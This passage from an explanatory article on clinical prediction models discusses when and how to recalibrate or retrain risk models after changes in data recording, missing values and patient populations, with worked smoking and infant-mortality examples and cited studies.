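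The model was weak to begin with, and even the best updates barely beat the score of about 0.115 that would come from giving every patient the average risk for the whole period. The timing also favored the updates, because each one used one-year outcomes from the previous quarter's patients, which nobody would have known in time.

One way to choose an update is a *closed testing procedure*, which *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends to outcomes with several categories. The analyst first tests whether a full refit fits the new data significantly better than the original model. If it doesn't, the analyst keeps the original model. Otherwise the analyst tries the intercept shift and then logistic recalibration, and stops at the first one that fits about as well as the refit. On the lung transplant data, using one quarter of data at a time,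 this procedure still chose a full refit in five of 24 quarters, and the resulting predictions had an overall calibration slope of only 0.12.

Even a slope is hard to estimate with few outcomes. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the 95% interval for the slope is 0.46 wide on average with 100 outcomes and 0.33 wide with 200. An analyst with 100 deaths could therefore easily multiply a model's log-odds by 0.8 or 1.2 when the model needed no correction. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports that a COVID-19 model required 182 outcomes to estimate the ratio of observed to expected outcomes with reasonable precision, and 408 to estimate the slope.

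The weakness of an intercept shift is that it leaves the calibration slope uncorrected, which matters when recording changes. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues simulated old and new populations in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (August 2026). In one simulation, the mix of patients and the outcome rate changed, and the true weight on one input fell from 0.9 to 0.5. After an intercept shift, the slope was about 0.75. Logistic recalibration brought it to between 0.95 and 1.00 on average, but it ranged from about 0.72 to 1.29 across separate runs. A model fitted only to the new data did worst, with a typical slope of 0.73, although it had the minimum recommended sample.

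Fitting a new model from scratch led to the same problem in real data from a small region. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, updated a model of five-year survival in England. A new model fitted to 235 patients in the North East had a slope of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.727. The old model, fitted to 53,728 earlier patients from other regions, had a slope of 1.01 and an AUROC of 0.786 on the same people.

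Sometimes a model needs only a change to its intercept. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020, using a registry that kept its definitions unchanged. When they tested a model on patients admitted later than those it was trained on, the calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, predicted mortality was 44.4% and observed mortality was 40.5%. Changing the intercept would remove most of that error. But a change in recording often affects only some patients, and a single shift for all patients can't correct that.

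### Correcting the total without correcting the group

In the earlier smoking example, a model trained on complete records correctly predicts a 10% risk of readmission for smokers, who are 20% of the 10,000 patients, and 2% for everyone else. Suppose some hospitals, with 2,000 of the patients, then drop the smoking question, and the program fills the gaps with "no". Here are the predicted readmissions after three possible updates:

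| | Question dropped | Question still asked | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual readmissions | 72 | 288 | 360 |
| Old model | 40 | 288 | 328 |
| Intercept shift | 44 | 316 | 360 |
| Intercept and slope | 48 | 312 | 360 |
| Separate shift for each group | 72 | 288 | 360 |

The intercept shift makes the predicted total exactly right. But predictions at the hospitals that dropped the question are still 39% too low, and predictions elsewhere, which had been correct, are now 10% too high. Adding a slope hardly helps, because a non-smoker at one hospital and a patient of unknown status at another still have the same recorded answer and therefore get the same prediction.

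The separate correction gives each pattern of missing values $m$ its own shift:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{new}} = a_m + \text{logit}\,p_{\text{old}}$$

Here $a_m$ is 0.60 for patients without a smoking answer and zero for everyone else. To set these values, the analyst needs a flag for missing answers, or at least to know which hospitals dropped the question.

If the model has other inputs related to smoking, their weights should change too when the answer is missing. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, show why pattern sub-models give the smallest expected error. The overall error is a weighted average of the errors within patterns:

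$$E[\text{loss}] = \sum_m P(M=m)\;E[\text{loss} \mid M=m]$$

Because the separate models share no weights, making each one as accurate as possible also minimises the total.

The sample needed depends on how many deaths occur among patients with that pattern. About 100 deaths pin down a shift to within roughly 20%. If a share $s$ of patients have the pattern and their risk is $r$, the analyst needs records for about $100/(s\,r)$ patients in all. For US births, using 2024 death rates:

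| Pattern | Share of births | Risk of death | Births needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states lose an item | 6% | 0.55% | 300,000 |
| Random fault deletes an item | 0.1% | 0.55% | 18 million |
| Birth weight not stated | 0.026% | 17.4% | 2.2 million |

The country has 300,000 births in about a month, but a hospital with 5,000 births a year would need 60 years to reach that number. The rarest pattern in the table requires far fewer births than the random fault because so many babies without a recorded weight die.

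A small hospital's updating data may not include any deaths. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulates recalibrating models on 100 or 500 local records, and counts an attempt as failed if every record has the same outcome. At the US infant death rate, 58% of samples of 100 births and 6% of samples of 500 would contain no deaths. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their data through health information exchanges. Until the data include enough deaths, a correction that doesn't need later outcomes, such as masking training records, may be safer.

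The new records also have missing values. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, 68.3% of the records for updating one model could have been deleted for this reason. Deleting them would calibrate the model only for the minority of patients with complete records, so the analyst should fill in missing values the same way the clinic does.

### How far back to train

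An analyst who retrains a model has to decide which years to include. Including more years adds deaths to the training data, but the older records may have been collected on a different form.

Suppose the earlier form, which missed half of all smokers without flagging them, was used for eight years with 10,000 patients a year, and a new form then recorded every smoker for two years. Patients with a "no" for smoking now have a real readmission risk of 2.00%, but a model trained on all ten years predicts 2.73%, which is 36% too high. The latest year alone has 160 readmissions among 8,000 such patients, so an estimate from that year could be off by up to about 15% in either direction. Using the latest two years would cut that to 11%. In this case, including the old records adds more error than it removes. An analyst could still use all ten years by adding an input for the version of the form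 and letting the effect of smoking differ between versions.

Old records can also protect a model, because they may contain gaps that recent records lack. The best evidence comes from EMDOT, a framework that imitates how a developer would have trained models at each date in the past, then tests them on every later date. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, applied it to eight datasets. They compared logistic regressions trained on all past data with ones trained only on the latest four years, or four months for COVID-19. (The X-ray models were neural networks.)

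| Data | Records | Higher AUROC as models aged |
|---|---|---|
| US breast cancer, 1975–2013 | 462,023 | All past data |
| US lung cancer, 1975–2013 | 457,695 | All past data |
| US colon cancer, 1975–2013 | 254,112 | Little difference |
| US COVID-19 patients in hospital, 2020–2022 | 941,140 | Latest four months |
| Pennsylvania COVID-19 patients, 2020–2022 | 35,293 | All past data |
| Boston intensive care, 2009–2020 | 53,050 | All past data |
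| US liver transplant candidates, 2005–2017 | 143,709 | All past data |
| Boston chest X-rays, 2010–2018 | 376,204 | All past data |

In the last four rows, including old data probably helped because it increased the total amount of data. When the researchers cut the full history down to the size of the recent window, the two datasets gave about equally good results.

For lung cancer, however, models trained on the full history did better than the recent-window models once both were 8 to 22 years old, even after the same cut. This seems to be due to changes in what cancer registries recorded. In 1988, they introduced a set of items on how far a tumour had spread, and the AUROC jumped. They removed those items in 2003. Models whose training window began after 1988 had no training examples without the items, and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Models also trained on patients diagnosed before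 1988 avoided the drop, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to predict without the items.

Including old records clearly worsened performance only in the national COVID-19 data, and missing data may have had little to do with it. The disease and its treatment changed within months, and there were so many patients that a short window held enough data for training. EMDOT measures discrimination, so it can't show which window gives the best calibration.

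A developer can also keep the old records but use recent ones to set the model's average predicted risk. In the COPD study, Elayan and colleagues had records of patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012. A model that treated all these patients alike had a calibration intercept of 0.283 on patients diagnosed over the following two years. When they adjusted the model to patients diagnosed from 2010 onwards, the intercept fell to about 0.07, and they did not use any outcomes from the test period. The model fills gaps with medians and has missingness indicators, and 69% of patients had no result for its main lung function test. Its predictions could therefore be accurate on average but still be wrong for patients with or without that result.

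There is less evidence on using the latest year alone. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues cite a comparison of kidney injury models in which a model rebuilt each year from the previous year's data alone did worse than one that analysts updated with older data as well, when monitoring showed a need.

How often to retrain depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, which admits about 38 emergency patients a day. The average error in the predicted number of daily admissions was 2.6 with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. By 2024, the model retrained weekly was off by 1.8 admissions a day. The model that was never retrained was off by 10.6, although its AUROC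 had fallen only from 0.852 to 0.799. The hospital soon knows whether it admitted a child, but infant deaths take too long to count for monthly retraining on the latest births.

### Earlier attempts to make updating unnecessary

In the early 2020s, researchers hoped to train models that would keep working without updates. *Domain generalisation* looks for patterns that hold in several past periods and so may also hold in the next one. *Domain adaptation* also uses later patients' inputs, but not their outcomes. One method trains a neural network so that the average and spread of its internal values match across periods.

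*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on Boston intensive care patients. Models trained on data from 2008 to 2016 predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator in 2017 to 2019. Some methods did slightly better than ordinary training and others slightly worse, and the researchers concluded that neither approach made models more robust. Newer data helped more reliably. Adding data from 2011 to 2016 to a model trained on 2008 to 2010 raised its AUROC by up to 0.049, and training on data from 2017 to 2019 raised it by up to another 0.071.

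Matching inputs across periods could make predictions worse after a change in recording. Suppose the patients recorded as "no" for smoking used to include many smokers whose smoking wasn't recorded, and now include none. A method that makes the earlier and later "no" groups look alike can't give them different risks.

Pretrained models did better. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, trained neural networks on records from Stanford's hospitals to predict which medical codes each patient would have on their next day of care. They then used each network's summary of a patient as the input to a logistic regression. These are the falls in AUROC between 2009–2012 and 2017–2021 for two of the outcomes, compared with a logistic regression on ordinary inputs:

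| Outcome | Pretrained | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 7.3% | 4.4% |

For long hospital stays, the pretrained model's average fall over the later periods was 1.3%, compared with 4.5%. Its calibration results were mixed, so it might still need an intercept shift. The largest network had 42 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The study covers one health system and didn't isolate changes in missing data from other changes over time.

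### Updates that make predictions worse

Retraining can build a temporary fault into a model. Because infant deaths take so long to count, a model refitted to births from 2023 couldn't be in use before 2025. If a software fault deleted an item in 2023 and somebody repaired it the next year, the refitted model would be wrong in every year a hospital used it. Davis and colleagues point out that fixing the technical error is sometimes enough to restore accuracy. A hospital can reconnect a renamed heart-rate field, for example, without waiting for new data on deaths.

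A model's performance may drop because it is being used on different patients, even if the model and its inputs haven't changed. Davis and colleagues describe a model of suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital typically had to screen 19 patients for each flagged patient who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 this number rose to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group. Among the original kind of patient, it was still only 22. An intercept shift fitted to everyone would have unnecessarily lowered predictions for those patients too.

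Outcomes can also change because a model is in use. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for some patients, the hospital calls everyone above 6%, and the calls halve the risk. A model refitted on the new outcomes would predict a 5% risk for these patients, so the calls would stop and their risk would return to 10%.

Changes in how outcomes are recorded are just as dangerous, because updating a model assumes that the new outcomes are correct. In the Polish registry, 921 records from two centres had an outcome code whose meaning nobody could confirm. Liberski and colleagues counted these patients as survivors because the other fields suggested they had survived, and 756 of them were in the last period. If an analyst dropped those 756 records as unclear, observed mortality in that period would rise from 40.5% to 47.6%. A model that had seemed to overpredict deaths could then seem to underpredict them,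 and the analyst might adjust it in the wrong direction.

A different definition of the outcome can have an even larger effect. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* tested a model on data in which 11% of patients had the outcome, compared with 1% in the data used to develop it, partly because the definitions differed. The model predicted only 18% as many outcomes as were observed, and raising its intercept by 2.0 made the totals agree. That correction is right for the new definition but would be badly wrong under the old one.

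An update can also improve predictions on average but worsen them for one group, as the shift in the smoking example did at hospitals that still asked the question. In the veterans' surgery study, updates meant to calibrate the models for the whole population did not restore accuracy in two of the three models, and they helped some groups more than others.

The same can happen between regions. In the COPD study, the model needed an intercept shift of 0.283 nationally, but 0.455 in London and 0.001 in the North East. A single national shift would have corrected too little in London and might have made good predictions worse in the North East. However, the North East had only 235 patients, and the 95% interval for its shift ran from −0.25 to 0.34, so the national shift could also have been right there.
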